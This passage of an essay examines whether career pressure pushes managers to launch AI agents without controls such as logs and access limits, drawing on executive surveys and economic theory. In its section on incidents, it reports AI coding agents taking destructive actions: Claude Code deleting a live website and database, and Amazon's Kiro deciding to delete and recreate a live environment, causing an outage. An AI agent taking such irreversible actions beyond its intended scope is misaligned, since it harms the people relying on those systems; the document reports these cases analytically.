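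The written comments show the same split. One chief executive wanted the board to be "more cautious and deliberate", while a director wanted the chief executive to push the organisation to look for opportunities more aggressively. But another director urged chief executives not to make "rash decisions" just because they felt they were falling behind.

Directors who were less sure of their knowledge of AI were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly. Those with more permissive views on governance were also the most frustrated with the pace. This is a problem for a company whose agent still has no log, because the directors who press hardest for a launch may be the least likely to ask about the controls.

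These answers don't show how often chief executives disagree with their own boards, because BCG doesn't say that it surveyed both at the same companies. Chief executives also have a reason to blame haste on their boards. Three-quarters of the respondents came from private companies, so the results are weak evidence about pressure from the stock market.

If boards are rushing, the pressure on a chief executive may come from the directors, who are supposed to look after the owners' interests. Suppose the directors know that the retailer's log is unfinished and still want the refund agent live this quarter. A chief executive who launches it is carrying out the owners' wishes, and any misjudgement is the board's. But if the directors formed their view from headlines, and she approves a launch she knows is a mistake to keep her job, career pressure has caused a premature deployment. The 60% figure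 doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

Chief executives estimated that 35% of their performance evaluation depends on consistently hitting goals for the return on AI, while directors estimated 27%. Managers act on what they believe their employers reward, so some chief executives may feel more pressure than their boards intend. But both estimates concern financial returns, and an agent that pays fraudulent refunds would reduce those returns.

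### Late, wasteful or to blame

A chief executive who says she could lose her job over AI might be afraid of moving too late, of spending money without results, or of being blamed for an incident. These fears lead to different decisions, but survey questions that mention only "failure" combine them.

Executives who fear being late have a reason to launch early. Mollman reports that Florian Douetteau, Dataiku's chief executive, told a conference that chief executives worry about being replaced by an "AI-first" successor if they move too slowly. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Anxiety Deemed Top Business Risk in 2026* reports a survey by the business-services company Vistra in which 45% of executives said they would leave a company that lagged significantly in AI adoption. But when BCG asked chief executives which description best matched how they felt about investing in AI, only 26%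 in Britain, 23% in the United States and 3% in India chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind". In every region, more of them chose confidence that AI will pay off. They could pick only one answer, so some of the confident ones may have felt pressure too.

Fear of wasted spending seems to have become more common than fear of being late. In Dataiku's 2026 survey, 65% of respondents worried more about over-investing while many suppliers compete and none clearly leads, and 35% worried more about under-investing while they waited for a clear leader. According to Dataiku, respondents fear committing too early and getting locked into contracts with the wrong suppliers.

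This fear can delay a launch or speed it up, depending on whether the company is already paying for the agent. Before the retailer signs a contract for its refund agent, the fear gives the head of customer service a reason to wait and compare suppliers. Once the retailer is paying $40,000 a month for an agent still in testing, the fear gives her a reason to launch, because a live agent at least produces savings she can report.

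Estimates of how strictly companies will demand a return from AI vary with the wording of the question. BCG asked executives of all kinds what their organisation planned to do if AI did not have the desired financial effect within twelve months, and only 6% said they would pull back. Human Resources Director's *7 in 10 employers ready to cut AI budgets* reports a survey of 2,850 senior executives for the employment company G-P, in which nearly 70% were prepared to cut AI budgets if they missed their 2026 goals. Both results could be right, since an executive may plan to continue and still be prepared to cut. But either survey alone would give a misleading picture of how much pressure managers are under to show results.

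Fear of being blamed for an incident usually gives executives a reason to wait for controls. Dataiku found in 2026 that 79% of chief executives were concerned about legal exposure from AI agents, and 57% thought that being unable to explain an AI decision could cause a crisis of trust. In a separate Dataiku survey, described by Virtualization Review (2025), 52% of data leaders said they had delayed or blocked agents over a lack of transparency. In Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026), 85% of 600 chief information officers said that gaps in tracing or explaining AI decisions had delayed or stopped projects, and 74% thought their role was at risk.

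Concerns about security may be adding to this fear. *Boardroom AI talks turn from job cuts to cyber threats* (Revell, 2026) reports that Tim Walsh, the US head of the accounting firm KPMG, said in November that his conversations with executives about AI now centre on transforming the business and on cyber risks.

Chief executives planned to deploy agents despite their doubts. The share confident in deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% between Dataiku's two surveys, but 83% still expected to have agents in full production during 2026. Only 25% of chief information officers said they could monitor all their agents in real time. Career pressure could explain this pattern, but so could competition. A breakdown showing whether the chief executives who feared for their jobs were also the ones planning to deploy without monitoring would be more informative than any of Dataiku's headline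 figures.

Some companies may satisfy an impatient board without deploying much AI. Three-quarters of the executives in WRITER's survey said their company's AI strategy was more for show than for guidance. This fits Li's finding that investors briefly reward talk about AI.

### AI targets in pay

Pay contracts are better evidence than opinions because companies commit money to them, but few contain AI targets. In a review published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer examined about 2,500 proxy statements, the documents companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. Only 58 companies, or 2%, took AI into account in executives' incentive pay. Of those 58, 12%, or about seven, used an explicit AI measure. The rest considered AI as part of a broader goal or when assessing an executive individually.

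Mercer, another pay consultancy, found AI pay measures to be more common among the largest companies. Of 145 S&P 500 companies that had filed early in 2026, 14% had an AI measure in their annual bonus plans and 2% in their long-term plans, while 48% mentioned AI as an accomplishment. If 14% held for the whole index, about 70 companies would have an AI measure in their annual bonus plans, more than Pearl Meyer found in a sample several times larger. Either the early filers were unusual or the two consultancies counted differently. Even on Mercer's figures, more than three times as many companies mentioned AI as an accomplishment as tied annual bonuses to it.

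*AI as a Performance Metric*, by Batish and Gordon, describes some of the targets. The chipmaker Qorvo based 20% of its 2025 long-term plan on exploring and deploying AI tools that raise productivity. Juniper Networks based 10% of its annual plan on winning "the AI opportunity", but it sells networking equipment for AI, so this was partly a sales target. Ralph Lauren planned to replace its sustainability measures with measures of executives' knowledge and use of AI.

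Qorvo's target is the closest to the incentive in the refund example because it rewards deployment. Pearl Meyer warns that such a target can reward the rollout of tools that nobody uses. It could also reward the rollout of an agent without a log. But targets can reward controls too, and one financial company in Pearl Meyer's review ties pay to milestones for AI governance as well as deployment.

The bonuses tied to AI targets are probably small compared with the cost of losing the job. If a chief executive has a $2 million annual bonus and 5% of it depends on AI deployment, she has $100,000 at stake. Median pay for chief executives in the S&P 500 is $16.5 million, so at that level each one-point increase in the chance of losing a year's pay has an expected cost of $165,000. A slight change in how secure she feels could therefore matter more than the target in her contract. Few companies have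 AI targets, which is evidence against a widespread formal incentive to rush, but executives may still have an informal one.

### Departures linked to AI

Boards can also pressure executives by dismissing some of them. *The AI era is turning Corporate America into a CEO churn machine* (Zillman, 2026) reports that S&P 1500 companies appointed 168 new chief executives in 2025, the most in more than fifteen years. That is about 11% of the companies, and it includes retirements and all other departures. Average tenure fell from 9.2 years to 8.5 in a year. Zillman notes that AI is only part of the reason, since boards had also delayed replacing chief executives during the pandemic.

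Zillman's clearest example is Adobe. Its chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, announced in March 2026 that he would step down, which she attributes at least partly to investors' impatience with the company's transition to AI. Adobe's shares had fallen by 25% since January, and investors were unimpressed by its revenue from AI. But Adobe sells software that AI threatens to replace. Investors were worried about what it could sell, which is a different problem from how soon it gave agents access to its own systems.

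Other departures are weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that PayPal's board removed Alex Chriss because the "pace of change and execution" did not meet its expectations, but that explanation does not mention AI. James Quincey of Coca-Cola and Doug McMillon of Walmart both said they were making way for someone who could complete the next transformation. Solis (2026), in *What it means when CEOs Step Down Because the Future of AI*, takes such statements as a sign that AI is redefining leadership. But neither departure was a dismissal, and Zillman writes that McMillon, by all accounts, left on his own terms. Departing chief executives also have good reason to choose a flattering explanation.

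If boards choose successors for their ability to lead an AI transformation, an executive may want a launch on her record even if no one has lost a job for lacking one. BCG's statistical model of departures at 1,200 large companies gives her less reason to worry about AI in particular. It links a campaign by activist shareholders to a 24% higher likelihood that the chief executive will leave, but BCG reports no comparable estimate for falling behind in AI.

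### What investors ask for

Zillman reports that activist shareholders ran a record 255 campaigns in 2025, and that 32 American chief executives resigned within a year of a campaign, 38% more than the average for the previous four years. These campaigns covered all kinds of complaints. On AI, the finance professor Dirk Jenter told her that investors see billions going into the technology and very little coming back in the short term.

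SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes proposals in which shareholders ask Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report the revenue their AI products generate. The proposals concern spending on data centres and seek evidence of a return, not faster deployment. A company could respond by cancelling agents that don't pay for themselves, or by rushing agents out of testing so that it has savings to report.

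### Managers further down

Almost all of this evidence concerns top executives, who seldom decide when a refund agent goes live. The head of customer service is more likely to feel the pressure indirectly, through two or three superiors. WRITER's survey suggests that some of it reaches her level, since 77% of executives said that employees who refuse to become proficient in AI won't be considered for promotion or leadership roles. But she could meet that standard by using AI well, without launching an agent early.

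The people responsible for the controls may feel the pressure more directly. In ADAPTOVATE's poll, 90% of executives worried that their most promising pilots were not spreading through the company, and 82% blamed slow progress on internal gatekeepers, including those who oversee AI models.

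## How controls come to be skipped

A manager who has to launch sooner than her engineers would like could drop features, pay for more engineers, or launch without the log and the access limits. The claim about career pressure assumes that she skips these controls. A theory about workers with several tasks explains why she might.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Rewards then make people work harder and also draw their attention towards whatever earns the reward.

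One of their examples is a homeowner who hires a builder. Homeowners seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. They can check the completion date, but they can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. In the model, the builder willingly does a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides it between punctuality and care, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, he spends all his time on punctuality, because an hour of care takes the same effort and earns nothing. When a job done without any care is worthless, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee and no bonus.

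Most engineers would not drop all their other work for a small bonus, so a milder example is more realistic. Suppose the retailer's engineers have ten weeks to divide between launch features, such as handling more kinds of return, and access limits. The company gains 40f − 2f² thousand dollars from f weeks on features and 60s − 3s² thousand dollars from s weeks on access limits. The best division is four weeks on features and six on limits, because extra time on either would then add value at the same rate, $24,000 a week.

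The company measures the features by counting the share of requests the agent can handle. Nobody measures the limits. The engineers care about both, since they take some pride in their work and would have to clean up after a fraud. But the larger the launch bonus, the more weight they give to a dollar of features than to a dollar of limits:

| Weight on features compared with limits | Weeks on features | Weeks on limits | Value of features | Value of limits | Total |
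|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 6 | $128,000 | $252,000 | $380,000 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 5 | $150,000 | $225,000 | $375,000 |
| 6 times | 8 | 2 | $192,000 | $108,000 | $300,000 |
| Only features count | 10 | 0 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

A weak bonus does little harm, but a strong one, with a weight of six, costs the company $80,000. The part it measures still improves by half, so the head of customer service can truthfully report that the bonus worked.

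The theory predicts that people will neglect unmeasured work, which includes staff training and documentation as well as controls. It also predicts that they will implement the controls that somebody checks. If an auditor tests the refund cap before launch, the engineers will build the cap but may neglect the log.

### Output and defects in five factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested this theory in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. They offered workers a quantity bonus worth about 40% of base pay. The factories inspected quality only lightly and couldn't trace defects to individual workers, but the researchers secretly hired inspectors who could.

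Among 126 workers, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The effect was largest among workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29.0% and defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate raised their output by only 3.7%, probably because they were near their limit before the bonus, and showed no clear change in defects.

Most earlier studies had found small trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because the employers in those studies could see the quality of the work. An earlier experiment in one of the same five factories used tasks with visible quality and found no trade-off. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline. The referees sent their reports sooner, and their advice to the editor, who knew who they were, was as good as before. But their anonymous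 reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

The head of customer service is on a salary, like the workers who reacted most, and her superiors can't easily see the state of the log. The effect should therefore be in the same direction for her, but its size may differ because running a refund desk is more complex than assembling clocks, and she could lose her job over a serious fraud.

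### Launches are visible and prevented incidents are not

Concern for reputation can have the same effect as a bonus. *Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) reviews how managers use investments to build a reputation. It describes visibility bias, the temptation to make short-term indicators of success look better. Managers can point to an agent's launch date, its announcement and the number of refunds paid, but they cannot count the frauds that the access limits prevented.

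Even a superior who wants to reward caution has little evidence of which managers were cautious. Suppose half of all managers build the limits, which prevent every serious fraud, and the other half launch without them and face a 4% risk of one each month. If a manager goes six months without a serious fraud, the chance that they built the limits rises only from 50% to 56%, because 78% of those who skipped them would also have had none.

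Hirshleifer describes a second temptation, which is to bring good news forward and delay bad news. Managers are not rewarded for keeping a log, and this temptation gives them a reason to avoid keeping one, because the log could reveal the agent's mistakes before their promotion.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) reports a similar pattern in more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. The title quotes an engineer at a car company. Supervisors who put off maintenance enjoyed a "grace period" of higher output before the machines began to fail. One project leader said he had risen by delivering troubled projects under pressure, because the company rewarded its heroes.

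Their account also explains how superiors can cause shortcuts without wanting them. Suppose a department needs six more hours of work per person each week, and its managers demand more effort. People find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The managers attribute all six hours to greater effort, so they conclude that pressure works and overestimate its effect on effort by a factor of three. A superior who sees the refund team meet an earlier date may draw the same conclusion if nobody mentions the log.

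Repenning and Sterman used interviews and company records without a comparison group, so they cannot say how much of the neglect came from pressure. They also stress that talented and dedicated managers fall into this trap. A tight schedule can therefore lead a company to skip its controls even if no manager is thinking about promotion.

### From a public promise to a missing log

At a large company, several people can each make a defensible decision and the agent can still go live without its controls. In the refund example, the chief executive might tell investors in February that agents will handle 40% of refunds by the end of June. The finance department would then count on savings from July onward, and the June deadline would become one of the head of customer service's goals for the year. To show progress in the meantime, the head of technology might set a target for 80% of refund staff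 to work with the agent every week.

A security review takes six weeks, but the agent isn't working until three weeks before the deadline, so the head of customer service asks for a ninety-day exception and gets it. The engineers have no time to create a login that can only pay refunds, so they give the agent a supervisor's login, which can also change customers' bank details. They postpone the log to "phase two". In July they start on another agent with its own deadline, and they never begin phase two.

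Granting an exception to a compulsory review does the most damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers who can't measure a task can protect it with rules instead of rewards. A compulsory review is such a rule, because it stops engineers from spending all their time on meeting the launch date. An exception removes the review but leaves the launch date in place.

Some companies set targets for AI use, or at least publish usage figures. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard ranking about 85,000 colleagues by how many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) they used. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a Microsoft engineer admits to using AI as much as possible for fear of appearing to use too little. Usage figures go up whether or not anyone has limited what the AI can do.

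Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that companies are pushing engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which reviews code for other companies, told her that it is easy to measure an increase in output but hard to measure what happens afterwards.

Her main example can be explained without career pressure. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it deleted the live site and a database with course data going back years. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the system had misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. People skip approval steps because they are tedious, and an owner with no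 superior to impress may skip them as readily as a manager.

### Pressure to approve

Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of pressure on the people who approve AI. TrendAI, the company's AI security business, surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision-makers, and 67% said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said they were overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand.

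These answers show that people who already know of a problem are often pressured to launch anyway. But someone who felt pressured may still have refused, and the question covered all AI, not just agents. The reasons given for overriding the extreme concerns also don't separate competition from career pressure, since "internal demand" could mean an ambitious superior or a sales team that is losing customers. TrendAI sells AI security, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

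According to CIO Dive, IBM surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives for a study released in June 2026, and 77% said that AI adoption was outpacing their governance, the rules, roles and checks a company uses to control its AI. Four in five felt pressure from their chief executive to transform the business with AI, and 70% said teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. According to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*, the same study found an average of 54 agent incidents per company in 2025, of which 17%, or about nine, were highly severe.

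Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries and found that 21% had a mature model for governing agents. Mature governance includes clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring and a complete record of its actions, similar to the controls in the refund example. Some of the other 79% had barely begun to use agents, so not all of them were running agents without controls. But 74% of respondents expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027.

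Controls can also be missing because nobody has the job of providing them. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research organisation, in which 37% said ownership of leadership decisions about AI was unclear or inconsistent. Where companies had integrated AI deeply, 85% reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% where companies were still exploring it. Companies may add governance as their use of AI grows, or only those with good governance may reach deep integration.

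IBM and Deloitte both sell help with governing AI, but another IBM survey suggests that managers cannot simply skip controls. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that, in a survey run from April to June 2026, 75% of 1,667 executives responsible for AI said governance, risk or compliance had delayed "AI-driven action".

The two IBM results can both be true. A company may hold up one agent for months and let another through in a week. Technology executives, who have to keep the systems safe, complained that adoption was too fast, while the people in charge of AI, who have to produce results, complained about delays. Each group may have noticed mainly the pressure that made its own work harder. IBM ran both surveys with Oxford Economics, so sponsorship can't explain the contrast. "AI-driven action" is also vague enough to cover a decision based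 on an AI forecast rather than a launch.

IBM's June study casts some doubt on the trade-off between features and controls. Companies that built governance and financial control into their AI systems deployed 16 times as many agents as others. The causation may run either way, since a company with thousands of agents can hardly manage without such controls. But if good controls make later launches easier, features and controls compete only in the short run, although a manager with four weeks left in the quarter still has to choose between them.

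None of these surveys compared managers who had more to gain from a launch with managers who had less. They show that pressure and gaps in control are both widespread, but not that career pressure caused the gaps.

### What it takes to blame career pressure

In a single case, an investigator with access to the company's records could go further. To blame career pressure for a missing control, the investigator would have to show four things:

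- Someone warned the manager before the launch that the control was missing. Otherwise she may simply not have known. An engineer's email about the unfinished log would be enough.
- She stood to gain personally from launching, or to lose from waiting. The gain could be a bonus, a promotion or a safer job.
- The reward set the date. If she launched two days before the bonus deadline, and no contract, busy season or rival's launch explains the date as well, the reward probably did.
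- Somebody knowingly put the control off. A project plan that moves the log to phase two shows this. An access limit that an engineer set up wrongly does not.

If any of these four pieces of evidence is missing, another explanation is possible. For example, a manager who had been warned and had a bonus at stake might still have launched because customers were leaving. Even all four together would not show that the launch was premature for the company.

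The test will also miss real cases, because a superior can make a manager fear for her job with a spoken remark that nobody writes down. When a case fails the test, career pressure may still have played a part, but outsiders have no good grounds for saying so.

### Amazon and Kiro

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, describes a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that they would normally need.

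Amazon disputes much of this. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

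A control was missing whether the AI or the engineer was to blame. The engineer's role had overly broad permissions, and Amazon began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems only after the incident. This is fair evidence that missing controls can lead to harm, though the harm was small.

The case for career pressure rests on Amazon's efforts to get its engineers to use AI. Rosner-Uddin reports that the company wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. About three weeks before the incident, Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) described an internal memo that steered engineers towards Kiro and said Amazon did not plan to support additional third-party AI development tools.

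There is little evidence of a warning. A senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable", but said so afterwards. Three employees said that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool, had been involved in an earlier outage, which could have served as a warning. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

Reports conflict on whether Amazon considers AI use when it evaluates employees. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* reports that Amazon's supply-chain technology team asked employees in reviews how they had used AI, a question previously limited to promotions of mid-level managers and above. In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, Amazon says it neither requires teams to use AI tools nor measures performance by usage. Several employees told the Financial Times that they worried managers were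 watching their usage anyway, according to Fortune. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated on an internal usage leaderboard after managers complained of too little AI use.

Even if usage did affect promotions, that would not explain this incident well. An engineer could meet a weekly target by asking Kiro to write a test or explain some old code, so the target gave nobody an obvious reason to let Kiro change a live system without a colleague's approval.

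There is no public evidence that a reward set the timing or that anyone knowingly deferred the missing control. No report mentions a launch date, bonus or review in mid-December. AWS says the permissions were broader than expected, which would make the lapse a mistake. It would be a deferral if managers had decided to let engineers use Kiro without a second approval because the usual rule slowed adoption, but nobody has published such a decision.

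Amazon also had business reasons to promote Kiro. It sells the tool to outside customers, and in the memo it asked engineers for feedback to improve it. The public evidence about the incident doesn't show that career pressure led anyone to skip a control.

An Amazon briefing note from March 2026 comes closer to a known warning. Written for engineers after several outages on the company's shopping site, it listed among the contributing factors new uses of generative AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Nolan reports, citing CNBC, that somebody deleted a reference to AI's role before the engineers' meeting. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal page, and that it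 introduced no new approval rules for AI-assisted work. The note concerned a different part of the company and came three months after the Kiro incident, so it can't show what anyone at AWS knew in December. It would, however, count as a warning to any managers who read it and then gave an agent broad access to the shopping site.

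## When career pressure delays decisions

Holmström expected managers who worry about their reputations to be too cautious, and several later economists reached similar conclusions. If this also holds for AI agents, career pressure could prevent more premature launches than it causes, but it would also keep companies from using agents that would have benefited them.

A delay alone is not evidence of career pressure. Most of the AI executives in IBM's survey said governance had caused a delay, but a security team that delays an agent because its access limits are unfinished is doing its job. The delay is a problem only if the company would have gained more by going ahead.

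### A better technology, but a riskier choice

In *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, Zwiebel (1995) showed that most managers may refuse an innovation even when it is plainly better than the industry standard. Employers judge a manager partly by comparing her results with those of other companies. The comparison is more accurate if she uses the same technology as everyone else.

Suppose the retailer and all its competitors use the same ordinary software for their refund desks. Luck typically raises or lowers the retailer's yearly refund desk costs by about $120,000. Most of this luck affects every retailer at once, as when a postal strike causes extra complaints, so the board can allow for it by looking at competitors' costs. That leaves about $50,000 of luck that the board could mistake for good or bad management.

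An agent with all its controls in place would save $30,000 a year and be no more exposed to luck. But if no competitor has one, the board cannot tell whether a bad year was the manager's fault or would have happened to anyone using that agent. The full $120,000 of luck then counts for or against her. If the board dismisses any manager whose result is more than $100,000 worse than it expects from an average manager with the old software, the chances of dismissal are:

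| Manager's usual result compared with the average | With the old software | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 better | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Average | 2% | 14% |
| $150,000 worse | 84% | 57% |

The average manager rejects the agent because adopting it would make her seven times as likely to lose her job. The very able manager can adopt it because her job is safe either way. The weak manager will probably be dismissed if the board judges her ability accurately, so she gains from being harder to judge. Zwiebel also found that managers of very high and very low ability are more likely to innovate than those in between.

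The weak manager's position can also lead her to launch prematurely. Suppose she launches the agent without its controls, and it loses the company $50,000 a year on average instead of saving $30,000. Her chance of dismissal is then 80%, still lower than if she had kept the old software. A chief executive who already expects the board to replace her is in a similar position.

This differs from reputational herding because the average manager may refuse the agent without bad evidence about it or a rival to copy, even if she is certain that it would save money. Her fear of dismissal depends on how the board reacts to a bad year. If the board made generous allowance for an unfamiliar technology, it would dismiss fewer of the managers who tried it, and she would have less reason to refuse.

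### Once everyone has an agent

The same reasoning favours adoption once the agent is standard. If every competitor has one, an average manager who also has one faces the 2% risk of dismissal. If she keeps the old software, her costs are $30,000 higher than her competitors' and the board can no longer allow for most of her bad luck. Her chance of dismissal rises to 28%, twice what it would be if she were the first to adopt.

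This gives her a strong reason to have an agent but a weaker one to launch it without its controls. If she waits ten weeks for the log, she differs from her competitors for only a fifth of the year. Her chance of dismissal is about 9%, assuming luck is spread evenly over the year. That is still more than four times the risk of launching on time, so a manager who cares mainly about her job may decide not to wait.

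Agents had probably not become the standard in most industries by late 2026, since even at large organisations fewer than half of McKinsey's respondents were scaling them. If boards judge managers as Zwiebel supposed, career pressure should still be discouraging the average manager in much of the economy from deploying agents, while encouraging managers at technology companies to deploy them. Most Italian firms also underestimated how many of their competitors used AI or robotics. Managers who make that mistake will keep treating the old software as the safe choice after it has stopped being one.

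### Too much change, then too little

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, by Prendergast and Stole (1996), considers a manager who makes a series of investment decisions about one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates what she has learned. Later she becomes too conservative and will not change her investments when new information arrives.

An example shows why both mistakes can make a manager look able. Suppose a manager has to decide what share of refund requests to give to an agent. Before any tests, everyone's best guess is 50%, give or take 20 percentage points. An able manager's tests typically miss the right share by 10 points, and a less able manager's by 25. If both use their evidence sensibly, the able manager typically changes her estimate by 18 points after the first round of tests, and the less able manager by 12. After a second round,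 the able manager changes hers by 6 points and the less able manager by 8, because the able manager had less left to learn.

Employers who understand this will see a big change as a sign of ability if a manager makes it at the start, but as a sign of poor ability if it comes later. A manager with good early results may therefore deploy the agent fully even though her evidence supports only a pilot. Six months later, she may refuse to scale the agent back even when the log shows that it is paying the wrong refunds.

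If the first results are bad, she may instead abandon an agent that needed another month of work, and refuse to reconsider after a much better AI model comes out. The theory therefore predicts that she will overreact, but not whether she will launch the agent or reject it. It assumes that her only motive is to influence what others think of her competence, so it does not depend on bonuses or the threat of dismissal.

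### Managers who hear that AI will replace workers

The theories of Zwiebel and of Prendergast and Stole are about thirty years old, so evidence on AI has to come from elsewhere. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain, and registered their analysis in advance. Each manager watched one of three videos, about two minutes long, and then reported their plans. The first video summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, the second summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

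The video on displacement reduced managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to advocate it by 0.44, compared with the neutral video. About two in three of those who saw the displacement video scored below the neutral group's average. The video on productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI. But it made managers whose teams seldom used AI more willing to advocate it.

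Managers may have retreated from AI because they feared for their own careers. A manager's pay and standing often depend on how many people report to her, and if software can do her team's work, the company may not need her either. The effect on adoption was larger among managers who had been planning to hire, perhaps because they felt they had more to lose. In the neutral group, managers were less keen on AI if they or their relatives had been unemployed.

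But the experiment did not isolate this motive, and some of the results do not fit it well. The managers who saw the displacement video also planned for teams about 0.2 standard deviations smaller than the neutral group did, and they became no more willing to argue for hiring or against layoffs. Managers defending their departments should have planned for larger teams and become more willing to make those arguments. Lower expectations of AI's benefits accounted for about 40% of the fall in intended adoption, and greater concern about its risks accounted for another 30%. Career fears might be part of the concern about risks or of the remaining 30%, but so might sympathy for staff or uncertainty.

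The managers also reported their intentions only minutes after the video. The questions covered AI in general and did not distinguish an agent that takes over a whole task from an assistant that drafts letters, though the agent might worry managers more. The results do not show that the managers were waiting for controls, because a manager who dislikes what AI does to jobs may oppose a fully controlled agent as readily as an unfinished one.

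Even so, people below the top can block a technology that their superiors want. Merritt and colleagues cite an earlier study of football factories in Pakistan, where workers misled the owners about a technology that would have cut costs, and few factories adopted it.

### Workers who follow AI less when others can see it

The career motive is clearer in a field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025). Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. The workers chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited to repeat it for $20, chosen partly on the advice of a human resources specialist.

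The specialist saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew which group they were in, and they knew that the specialist had instructions to pick whoever was likely to be most accurate with the same AI help.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, instead of 30.5%, when the specialist could see how much they relied on it, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Accuracy was supposed to decide whether they would be rehired, but they apparently used the AI's answers less because they feared looking dependent on it. The effect persisted when workers learned that the specialist had been told their records were good. Later in the job, workers chose which of their traits the employer would praise on their public profiles. More than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgement if the profile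 would also show how much they had used AI.

The workers had some reason to worry. When Almog had returning workers evaluate each other, they penalised a partner slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on the partner's accuracy. But career concerns may not explain the whole effect. In a companion experiment, people also followed AI less when others could see whether they did, even though no money depended on what the observers thought.

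The experiment studied freelancers deciding whether to take advice, whereas managers decide whether to let an agent act. A manager's superiors may also reward the opposite behaviour. At companies that rank employees by AI use or refuse to promote those who avoid it, being watched should make people use AI more. The experiment shows that people's concern for their image can change how they use AI, but the direction of the change depends on what they think their evaluators admire.

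It also suggests a problem with approval steps. If the retailer's log shows how often each employee accepts the agent's proposed refunds, some may reject good proposals to look independent. The human check that the company pays for could then make its refund decisions worse.

### Failing projects that continue

Career pressure can also affect a deployment after the launch. Psychologists call the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action "escalation of commitment". Barry Staw ran the classic experiment in 1976. Business students played executives who chose which division of a company to fund, learned how it had performed and then allocated more money. Other students made only the later allocation, after someone else had chosen the division. Students put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

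*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) explains why researchers compare people who started a troubled project with people who did not. Usually nobody can say how much more money the project deserves, so people who did not start it provide a more impartial standard. In the paper's four experiments, people responsible for a failing choice looked for the same information as everyone else, including bad news, but evaluated it in favour of continuing. A manager may therefore read her AI agent's entire log and still decide that the errors are temporary.

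Staw's result has not held up consistently. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation, as participants invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists this failure and one mixed result. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

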